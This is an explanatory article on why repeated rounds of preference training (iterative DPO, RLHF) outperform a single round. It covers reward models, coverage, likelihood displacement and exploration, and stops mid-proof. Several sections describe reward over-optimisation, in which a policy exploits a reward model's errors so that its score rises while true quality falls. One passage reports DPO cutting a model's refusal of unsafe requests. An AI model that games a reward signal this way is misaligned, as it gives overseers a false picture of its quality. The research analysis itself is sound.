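# Why repeated rounds of preference training improve language models more than a single round

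## How preference training works, once and in rounds

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments of which of two answers is better. This stage follows pre-training, where the model learns language by predicting large amounts of text, and usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example answers. Developers use comparisons rather than scores because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow*, raters often struggle to score an answer accurately and find it easier to choose between two.

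A developer can run this stage once, on a fixed set of comparisons, or in rounds, each time sampling new answers from the partly trained model and having those judged too. Training in rounds usually produces a better model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, find that methods that keep sampling from the model outperform methods limited to a fixed dataset in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons. Rounds help even in some experiments where no round adds new human judgments, and researchers still disagree about where the improvement comes from.

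### From comparisons to a reward

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, two answers to it, and a label marking the better one. Suppose the prompt is a request for a summary of a news report about a vote. The labeller picks the answer that gives the result over the one that leaves it out. Researchers usually write $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. They call the model in training the policy, written $\pi$, because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. The probability that the model produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$.

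A label is a single bit, and training needs something more graded than that. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

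Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The model also assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this is unreasonable when the labels come from many different raters, but they still assume it for most of their analysis, as most of the field does.

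An explicit reward model is a separate network $r_\phi$ that estimates the hidden score. Developers typically make one by copying the SFT model and adding a layer that outputs a single number. They then fit it to the preference pairs by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The loss is small when winners score well above losers.

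With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for a policy whose answers score highly without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the policy itself produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ allows more change. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

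Because text consists of discrete tokens, this objective cannot be differentiated directly through the sampling step. The classic solution is a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers from the current policy, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Direct preference optimisation

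Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid both the separate network and the reinforcement learning. They started from the KL-penalised objective and derived its exact solution, assuming $\pi$ could be any distribution.

Maximising $\mathbb{E}[r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$ is the same as minimising the average of $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big)$ over the policy's answers. The denominator there is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns the expression into a KL divergence plus a term that $\pi$ cannot influence. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

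$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This amounts to taking the reference model and scaling up the probabilities of high-reward answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

As it stands the formula is of little practical use, since computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

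$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. Any policy has one: an answer scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. And the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome $\beta \log Z(x)$, identical for both answers, cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy in training and the frozen reference model:

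$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with the implicit reward in place of $r_\phi$. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly, and almost zero for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

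The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, however, so training can reduce it while the chosen answer's probability falls, provided the rejected answer's falls faster. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on RLHF illustrates this with a run on a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the log probability of the chosen answers can drift down even as the margin widens. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. Whether that is harmless depends on coverage, the extent to which the training pairs include the answers that the trained policy may produce. Basic DPO does not use the policy's current outputs in training.

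### Two kinds of one-shot training, and how they go wrong

When people say that repeated rounds beat "one-shot" training, they may mean either of two baselines. One is offline DPO, in which the developer collects preference pairs beforehand and runs DPO on them. The other is RLHF in which the developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the pairs once, freezes it, and then optimises the policy against it for as long as seems sensible.

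Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of answers and labels. In RLHF with a frozen reward model, only the source of the scores is fixed, because PPO samples new answers from the current policy at every step. If repeated rounds beat offline DPO, the gain could therefore come from the fresh answers or from the extra labeller. A gain over RLHF with a frozen reward model is more likely to occur because that reward model has fallen out of date.

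The reward model falls out of date as the policy trains. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains why. The reward model learned from the SFT model's answers, but optimisation moves the policy away from the SFT model, so the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike any it saw in training. The policy can move very far. Dong and colleagues cite early work on Anthropic's Claude in which the average ratio between the trained policy's probability of an answer and the starting model's exceeded $e^{25}$, roughly 70 billion. If the reward model scores some of these unfamiliar answers too highly, optimisation pushes the policy towards them. Past some point the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

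Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every stage, and paying people to judge it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense with a design that many later experiments copy. They used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" standard in place of human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, a tenth of which were held back for validation, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

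The gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants that differ between the two methods, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where best-of-$n$ means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy likes best. On the best-of-$n$ curve quality peaks at $d = a/2b$, and by twice that distance it is back where it began. More data and larger proxies gave better gold scores. The KL penalty was less help than one might expect: in their reinforcement learning runs it acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

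Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, to find out how much a given amount of data can improve a policy. The improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer permits. Under this law, the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons raises it by about 0.7 units.

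DPO-type methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve above also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Much of the evidence on rounds depends on the gold-model design, which makes controlled comparisons easy to run. The design measures how well a method recovers the preferences of a network, which are tidier than those of people. Gao and his co-authors had the gold model always mark the higher-scoring answer as the winner. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) generates labels under the Bradley-Terry model in its main experiments, so the assumption behind every method tested there is true by construction.

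### Iterative DPO

DPO needs pairs, and nothing stops a developer from making new ones. Iterative DPO, with small variations, goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $K$ answers to each from the current policy.
2. Have a labeller score or compare the answers.
3. For each prompt, keep the best answer and the worst as a new preference pair, and discard the rest.
4. Run DPO on the new pairs, or on all pairs collected so far, to obtain the next policy.
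5. Optionally make that policy the new reference model. Return to step 1.

Answers from the policy in training, or from a very recent copy of it, are called on-policy data. Keeping the best and worst of eight answers gives DPO a wide gap to learn from. Dong and colleagues also see this as a form of exploration, because those two answers differ more than two ordinary samples would.

In their own recipe, they started from an SFT version of LLaMA-3-8B and ran three rounds of training with 20,000 prompts each. In each round, they sampled answers at two temperatures for variety, ranked them with a fixed reward model and ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on the accumulated pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline system, the iterated model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for their offline DPO model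 and 10.2% for the SFT model.

Some projects keep the SFT model as the reference model in every round, so the KL penalty always measures distance from the same starting point. Others update the reference model between rounds. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to explain the internal features of neural networks, ran two rounds of DPO and used the policy from round one as the reference model for round two, so the penalty in round two measured distance from that policy.

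The frequency of resampling can also vary. Every $s$ training steps, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) copies the current weights into the model that generates answers. At $s = 1$, the answers always come from the latest policy and DPO is fully online. When $s$ is very large, training approaches ordinary iterative DPO, whose data go slightly stale during each round.

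Developers now use DPO, iterated or not, alongside reinforcement learning. Lambert lists several 2025 models that still have a DPO-type stage, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, and judges that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one. LFM2's DPO-type stage used partly refreshed data and came before a final round of reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes recent systems as multi-stage pipelines that increasingly combine preference optimisation with online reinforcement learning.

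### Who labels the new answers

The labeller in step 2 may be an explicit reward model, a person, or the policy itself. This choice matters most for interpreting any result, because the labellers differ in whether they add information that the offline run did not have.

Most commonly, the developer trains a reward model before the first round and keeps it fixed. Comparing the iterated run with an offline run is fair if the reward model was trained on the same preference pairs as the offline run. If it was trained on a larger outside collection, Zhang and colleagues point out that improvement is to be expected, because the iterated run has access to more data. The reward model in the *RLHF Workflow* recipe was trained on such a collection, a wide mixture of public preference datasets, so some of the nine-point lead over offline DPO may come from outside labels rather than from the rounds.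 Using a stronger language model as the judge raises the same problem.

A developer may instead retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Wolf and colleagues simulate this over four rounds. In each round, they sample pairs of answers from the latest policy to 1,000 instructions, label them with a gold model, train a new reward model and optimise the policy against it with PPO. They can train the reward model on only the latest labels, all the labels so far, or a sample from each round. All three options include answers from the latest policy in the training data.

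In a third arrangement, the policy supplies its own labels. A developer can prompt it to judge its own answers, or can use its implicit reward to rank them. Neither method adds new evidence about human preferences, so the labels can only reflect what the model already learned from pre-training, fine-tuning and the original preference pairs.

Finally, people can label the new answers. The early Claude models and Meta's LLaMA-2 are the best-known cases that Dong and colleagues discuss. Both used PPO, so the human labels were used to train a reward model, whose scores then trained the policy. Few academic groups can afford human labeling, which is one reason so much published work relies on substitutes for human labels.

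| Labeller in each round | What its judgments rest on | New outside information? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model, fitted to the original pairs | The original labels | No |
| Fixed reward model, fitted to a larger collection | Labels the offline run never had | Yes, but none is added after the first round |
| Reward model retrained on fresh labels | New labels for the current policy's answers | Yes, in every round |
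| The policy's own implicit reward or judgment | The original labels and the starting model | No |
| People | New human judgments | Yes, in every round |

### Why the extra rounds should not help

Better results are puzzling only in the table rows marked "no", especially when the reward model is fitted to the same pairs that offline DPO uses.

Information theory has a result called the data-processing inequality. If someone computes B from A, without looking at anything else, then B cannot contain more information than A does about any third thing. Apply that here. Human preferences $r^*$ determine the labels in the dataset $D$. The developer computes a reward model $\hat r$ from $D$, and uses $\hat r$ to label a new set of answers $D'$. Each arrow in the chain $r^* \to D \to \hat r \to D'$ can lose information and none can add any, so

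$$I(r^*; D') \le I(r^*; \hat r) \le I(r^*; D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The new answers do come from a policy that absorbed a good deal about human taste in pre-training, but the offline run starts from the same policy. New prompts widen the range of questions without carrying any human verdict. Swamy and colleagues, who state the puzzle in these terms, also prove that under idealised conditions the two routes arrive at the same policy.

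And yet a gap appears even when the data are the same. Zhang and colleagues trained both ways from one SFT model with 2.8 billion parameters, on one set of pairs, with the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. After three rounds iterative DPO had an average win rate of 72.7% by the gold model's reckoning, against 63.3% for offline DPO. (It also took 2.67 hours against 0.92, part of which went on generating and labelling answers.)

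This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how much information is present but not how much of it a particular training procedure extracts. Sorting a telephone directory by number, for example, adds no information but makes it easier to find out who owns a number. Aouad and colleagues give a concrete version of the limit in a simplified model where the rewards of different answers are independent random draws. Their upper bound on improvement holds for every method of using a given set of comparisons, with or without a reward model, but a method can fall well short of it. If offline DPO does, repeated rounds could improve on it by wasting less of the information in the comparisons.

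Researchers have offered four explanations for why repeated rounds improve a model more than offline DPO does. The first is that pairs sampled from the current policy expose that policy's own mistakes, so training corrects those rather than the mistakes of an earlier or different model. The second is that a separate reward model fits the original labels better than DPO's implicit reward does, and the policy gains from this better fit when it trains on new answers the reward model has labelled. The third is that each round introduces statistical errors, which partly cancel over several rounds. The fourth attributes most of the gains to better judges, stronger optimisation and longer answers that evaluators happen to like, rather than to the rounds themselves.

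## The case that models gain from training on their own current outputs

DPO constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so training can move probability to answers that nobody compared. Researchers who attribute the gains from repeated rounds to on-policy data consider this the main weakness of offline DPO. They propose sampling answers from the current model, where newly probable answers are likely to appear, and having a labeller judge them.

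The general name for the problem is distribution shift: the model learns from one distribution of answers and then writes from another.

### Three answers, two of them compared

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The dataset has many comparisons of A with B, in which A wins 90% of the time, and none involving C. The developer runs DPO with $\beta = 1$.

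The loss is lowest when the win rate implied by the policy matches the observed one:

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{0.45} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{0.45}\right) = 0.9 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = 9$$

Every policy that makes A nine times as probable as B reaches this minimum, whatever it does with C. Here are two of them, P and Q:

| | Reference model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
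| Probability of A | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Probability of B | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.33 | 1.79 |

The developer wanted P. Q nearly always answers C, which is not in the preference data, and it makes even the preferred answer A only a fifth as likely as before. The KL penalty in the original objective would be large for Q because it is averaged over the policy's own answers. DPO computes its log ratios only on the answers in the pairs, so the calculation leaves out Q's 0.90 probability of answering C.

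If the developer now samples from Q, the labeller can compare C with the other outputs, and C's probability depends on those judgments. Two draws include C and either A or B 18% of the time, and eight draws include C and at least one other output 57% of the time. Suppose the labeller finds C no better than B, and so prefers A to C nine times in ten. If the developer adds these comparisons and keeps the original reference model, the DPO loss has a single minimum, at probabilities of about 0.88 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.02 for C. If the developer instead makes Q the new reference model, C's probability falls more slowly, to 0.52 after one more round and 0.11 after two. Had the labeller preferred C to A, the new pairs would have supported the move to C.

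The example depends on a dataset that leaves out an answer the starting model gives one time in ten. Two draws from the reference model would have paired C with another answer just as often as two draws from Q. Such gaps arise easily when the pairs come from other models. When the pairs come from the SFT model itself, the argument works only if training made common an answer that was rare at the start, say one in a thousand.

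### How much the data must cover

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, make a general form of the argument by comparing all the policies that DPO could return from a dataset with all those that PPO could return after fitting a reward model to the same dataset, assuming that both methods optimise perfectly. Every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss, since each reward model corresponds to a policy with the same loss. DPO can therefore also return any policy that PPO reaches by exploiting a flaw in the reward model. But DPO can also return policies that PPO cannot. In their example, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero, and the dataset contains a single comparison between the first two. DPO reaches its minimum once the loser's probability is zero, so it may return 0.1 for the winner and 0.9 for the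 third answer. PPO cannot give the third answer any probability, because its KL-penalised solution multiplies the reference probability, which is zero for that answer.

The proof depends on the reference model giving an answer zero probability. In the example with A, B and C, the reference model gives C some probability, so PPO could in principle also arrive at Q. But it would need a reward model that scored C about 6 points above B, when the data put A only 2.2 points above B. So in the ordinary case, where the probability isn't zero, the difference between the methods depends on how extreme the reward for an unseen answer can get.

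Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a statement about coverage. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probability for an answer and the probability under the distribution that supplied the data, which they take to be the reference model:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage means that one constant, $C_{\text{glo}}$, bounds this ratio for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a bound, $C_{\text{loc}}$, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model, so $C_{\text{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$. The analysis also assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, and that the learned reward, implicit or explicit, has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's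 answers. The shortfall from the best policy is then at most of the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF. Where global coverage fails, DPO has no guarantee, because some policy fits the data to within the allowed error and still has an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

Local coverage is enough for RLHF under one more assumption, that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model, so it scores at least as high on that objective as the reference model itself. The reference model's divergence is zero and its average reward is at least $-R'$, while the trained policy's average reward is at most $R'$. Therefore $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le 2R'/\beta$. Developers can keep the reward model's scores within such bounds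 by clipping or normalising them. DPO's implicit reward is a log ratio, which has no natural upper limit.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a bounded KL divergence still allows the ratio for a single answer to be as large as roughly $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\pi(y \mid x)}$. For an answer with probability 0.1 under a policy at a divergence of 2, that is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so Song and her co-authors have to assume that $C_{\text{loc}}$ is reasonably small. Their theorem is also limited to RLHF with a frozen reward model, and they leave methods that label fresh samples, such as iterative DPO, to future work.

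They did run an experiment that separates sampling from labelling. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples from the current policy. Nobody labels those samples. If the policy were drifting towards Q, most samples would be C, whose log ratio to the reference model is high, and the penalty would push C back down. (In the example, even a tiny penalty of this kind breaks the tie between the DPO solutions, in favour of one with C at about 0.14.)

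On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49, against 69 for DPO. A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. HyPO used no new judgments of answers, so they can't explain these gains. It still did worse than published PPO results on the same task, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than their theory allows for.

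### Failure and recovery over several rounds

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) contains two theorems about training in rounds. Both concern a prompt with one best answer, which wins every comparison, and $n$ inferior ones. Each of $M$ rounds draws two different answers, labels them and trains the model until the loss on all pairs so far is exactly zero.

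The failure theorem covers a fixed sampler. Suppose the sampler produces some inferior answer with probability at most $\epsilon$, while the policy at some stage gives that answer probability $c$ or more. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon M$, some policy fits every pair perfectly but gives the best answer probability no more than $1 - c$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $M = 100$ rounds, the chance that such a policy exists is at least 80%. As in the three-answer example, this is because a policy can fit the pairs without lowering the probability of an answer that never appears in them. The theorem shows that a bad solution exists but not whether training would find it.

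The recovery theorem covers sampling from the latest policy. A loss of exactly zero forces the loser's probability to zero, so the policy can never produce that answer again, and each round removes one more inferior answer. After more rounds than there are inferior answers, only the best is left. For real text this would take a very large number of rounds, because the number of possible wrong answers grows exponentially with length. The proof also depends on zero loss, which real training doesn't reach. If a round only partly suppresses a mediocre answer, that answer can be sampled again, win against a worse one, and regain its probability, and this can repeat indefinitely.

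*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes single training steps as well as rounds. It shows that, if answers are treated as unrelated to one another, a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true win rate against its rivals in the data is higher than the win rate the policy implies, and lowers it when the true rate is lower. An answer absent from the data gets no signal. On-policy pairs are informative because the policy often produces the answers it overrates, so those answers appear in the data and training can lower their probability when they lose comparisons.

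Their convergence result is less helpful to the case than it first appears. In a simplified model, where the policy is a normal distribution around a linear prediction and the reward is the negative squared distance from a target, they prove that repeated DPO homes in on the target. After $t$ rounds the remaining fraction of the initial error is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the starting variance. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact minimum, that the previous policy becomes the new reference model, and that the data in every round cover all possible answers. Under those assumptions it makes no difference whether the pairs come from the current policy. A single round with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$ gives the same formula, so what the rounds supply here is a weaker KL penalty.

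Another of their results does concern the choice of samples. When the policy is far from the target, pairing the best of $K$ draws with an ordinary draw increases the curvature of the loss, which speeds up learning. Close to the target, the curvature is at most about three quarters of that under ordinary sampling. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the policy trained on two successive rounds of improved answers beat the offline DPO policy 58.6% of the time. However, a separate reward model chose those answers, so the test combines the effects of fresh sampling and outside feedback.

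Xu et al. tested iterative DPO on a safety dataset, with Llama-2-7B as the base model. Offline DPO gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. When they sampled new answers from the same starting model and labelled them with a learned reward model, the rate rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after three. Helpfulness scores fell from −1.62 with offline DPO to about −3 in all four rounds, while PPO from the same starting model scored 4.47.

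Xu and colleagues' programming results fit this account less well. The labels came from running the programs against test cases, so they were close to perfect. On a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0% after offline DPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 22.4% after PPO. On another set, iterative DPO again left the model slightly worse than fine-tuning had, although when the model produced no correct program, the researchers used one from the dataset as the winner, so those pairs were only half on-policy. PPO also learns from the model's own outputs, so the results aren't evidence against on-policy data itself, but they show that fresh samples and reliable labels are not enough to make DPO work.

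### Why preferred answers lose probability

Real DPO runs make the preferred answer rarer, as Policy Q did. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO and finds that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers drop sharply, on test prompts as well as training prompts. It matters where the lost probability goes.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement and reproduce it by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to an average low of 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

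Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token $z$ by multiplying a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, with a vector $W_z$ belonging to that token. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the score of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, including the fact that both are refusals. What remains can point towards "Yes" more than towards "No". For longer answers, similarity can be scored using the model's hidden vectors, and pairs that score high do the most damage. DPO meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate on a standard test from 74.4% to 33.4%, and filtering out the most similar pairs prevented this.

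A fall in the probability of preferred answers can also be a good sign. Song and co-authors argue that if the data contain only mediocre answers, a model that learns well should make all of them less likely, including the preferred ones. They simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features. The training comparisons covered only 50 of the answers, and the best answer was not among them. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred answers and raised that of the unseen best one. When they removed the shared features, so that a comparison taught the model nothing about other answers, DPO still raised the probability of unseen answers on average, but regardless of their quality.

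Sampling helps because it shows which of these has happened. If OLMo-1B has started to answer "Yes", the next round's samples will contain "Yes", and a competent labeller will mark it down. But the good answer, "No", now has a probability of 0.01, so eight draws include it only 8% of the time. Without it, the labeller can only choose among worse answers. Keeping the old pairs in the training set is one way to keep the good answer. Fresh pairs can also cause displacement. The analysis by Razin and colleagues applies to on-policy pairs as much as to any others, and two answers from one model are often very similar.

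### Passive resampling and deliberate exploration

Iterative DPO learns about whatever the policy happens to produce. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can be hopelessly slow. They consider just two answers and an online version of DPO that labels one new pair per round, with labels from the true preferences. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087 there is a reference model for which, with a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ does, every policy stays at least 1/8 short of the best attainable objective for

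$$T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That comes to about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The culprit is a reference model that hardly ever gives the better answer. The policy starts out as a copy of it, so the better answer doesn't come up, and no label can reward what nobody has sampled. The same conclusion holds for iterative DPO with large batches and for offline DPO. It is a worst case, built around one unfortunate reference model, but it marks off what resampling can do: it corrects answers that the policy overrates and may never find answers that the policy underrates.

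Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) deliberately steers sampling towards unfamiliar answers. In each round, it samples one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model. It then minimises the DPO loss plus $\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$, where the $\tilde y_i$ are the reference model's answers. The added term makes these familiar answers less probable, which shifts probability towards answers with little evidence against them. If those answers turn out to be poor, the labels in later rounds reverse the shift. XPO's guarantee does not require the starting model to cover good answers, and in a preliminary experiment XPO needed much less preference data to match passive variants of DPO.

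The guarantee assumes that the labels reflect true preferences, even for unusual answers. But when the labels come from a reward model trained on the original pairs, exploration leads the policy towards answers for which the reward model had the least training data.

### How a reward model goes stale

This is a second distribution shift, in the labeller this time. Write $e(y)$ for the reward model's error on answer $y$. When the policy moves, the errors stay as they were, but the average gives them different weights:

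$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e(y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\, e(y)^2\right] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]$$

where $C$ is the coverage ratio from before. Take a reward model that is exactly right about A and B and wrong by one point about C. On the reference model's answers its mean squared error is 0.10. On Q's answers it is 0.90, though not one of its parameters has changed.

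Optimisation also causes larger errors than random drift would, because it favours the answers that the reward model overrates. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised solution multiplies the weight of an answer overrated by one point by an extra $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and divides the weight of an answer underrated by one point by the same factor. A reward model can therefore look accurate on held-out pairs from its original data and still cause over-optimisation.

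Sampling new answers does not help with this problem if the same frozen reward model labels them. It may even make the problem worse, because the policy keeps changing while the reward model does not. The solution is to retrain the reward model on new labels for the current policy's answers, as Wolf and his co-authors do in their simulation.

### What the account predicts, and what it takes for granted

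If stale answers limit offline DPO, a model should learn less from pairs generated by an old or unrelated model than from pairs it generates itself during training, even when the labels are equally good. The gap should widen as the policy moves away from the data. Resampling should help less under a strong KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift, or when the dataset already covers most of what the policy might write. Timing should also matter, so a model that receives the same freshly generated pairs in shuffled order should lose part of the gain. Researchers have tested this last prediction directly.

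The main objection is that, in the puzzling cases, the label on C is a guess. It comes from a reward model fitted to the same pairs that offline DPO used. Those pairs compare only A with B, so the reward model has to extrapolate to C, which no person judged. Resampling changes which of these guesses the policy learns from, but it doesn't add any data to base them on.

Defenders can reply that guesses of this kind are often good. If C shares B's faults, a reward model that has learned to recognise those faults will give C a low score, and the policy will learn something that the labels implied but the DPO loss didn't enforce. But this requires a labeller that is more accurate on unfamiliar answers than the policy is. If Q labelled its own samples by its implicit reward, C would score $\log(0.90/0.10) = 2.2$ and A would score $\log(0.09/0.45) = -1.6$. C would then beat A about 98% of the time,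 and another round of training would reinforce the mistake even though the data was fresh.

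## The case that a separate reward model learns more from the same labels

The second explanation for the gains is that an explicit reward model learns more from a set of labels than a policy trained on the same labels with DPO, so it usually judges new answers better. The policy then catches up by training on answers that the reward model has ranked. Swamy and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation, though they first prove that under ideal conditions the policy would learn as much from the labels as the reward model does.

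### Why the two routes should end at the same policy

Every policy has an implicit reward, so a network that can express a set of policies can also express a matching set of reward functions. Suppose the explicit reward model can express exactly those functions and training always finds the best fit. The proof then takes three steps.

1. **Fit the reward.** The developer picks the reward function that makes the labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. DPO minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it makes the same choice. The explicit reward is therefore the implicit reward of the DPO policy, up to a constant for each prompt: $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$.
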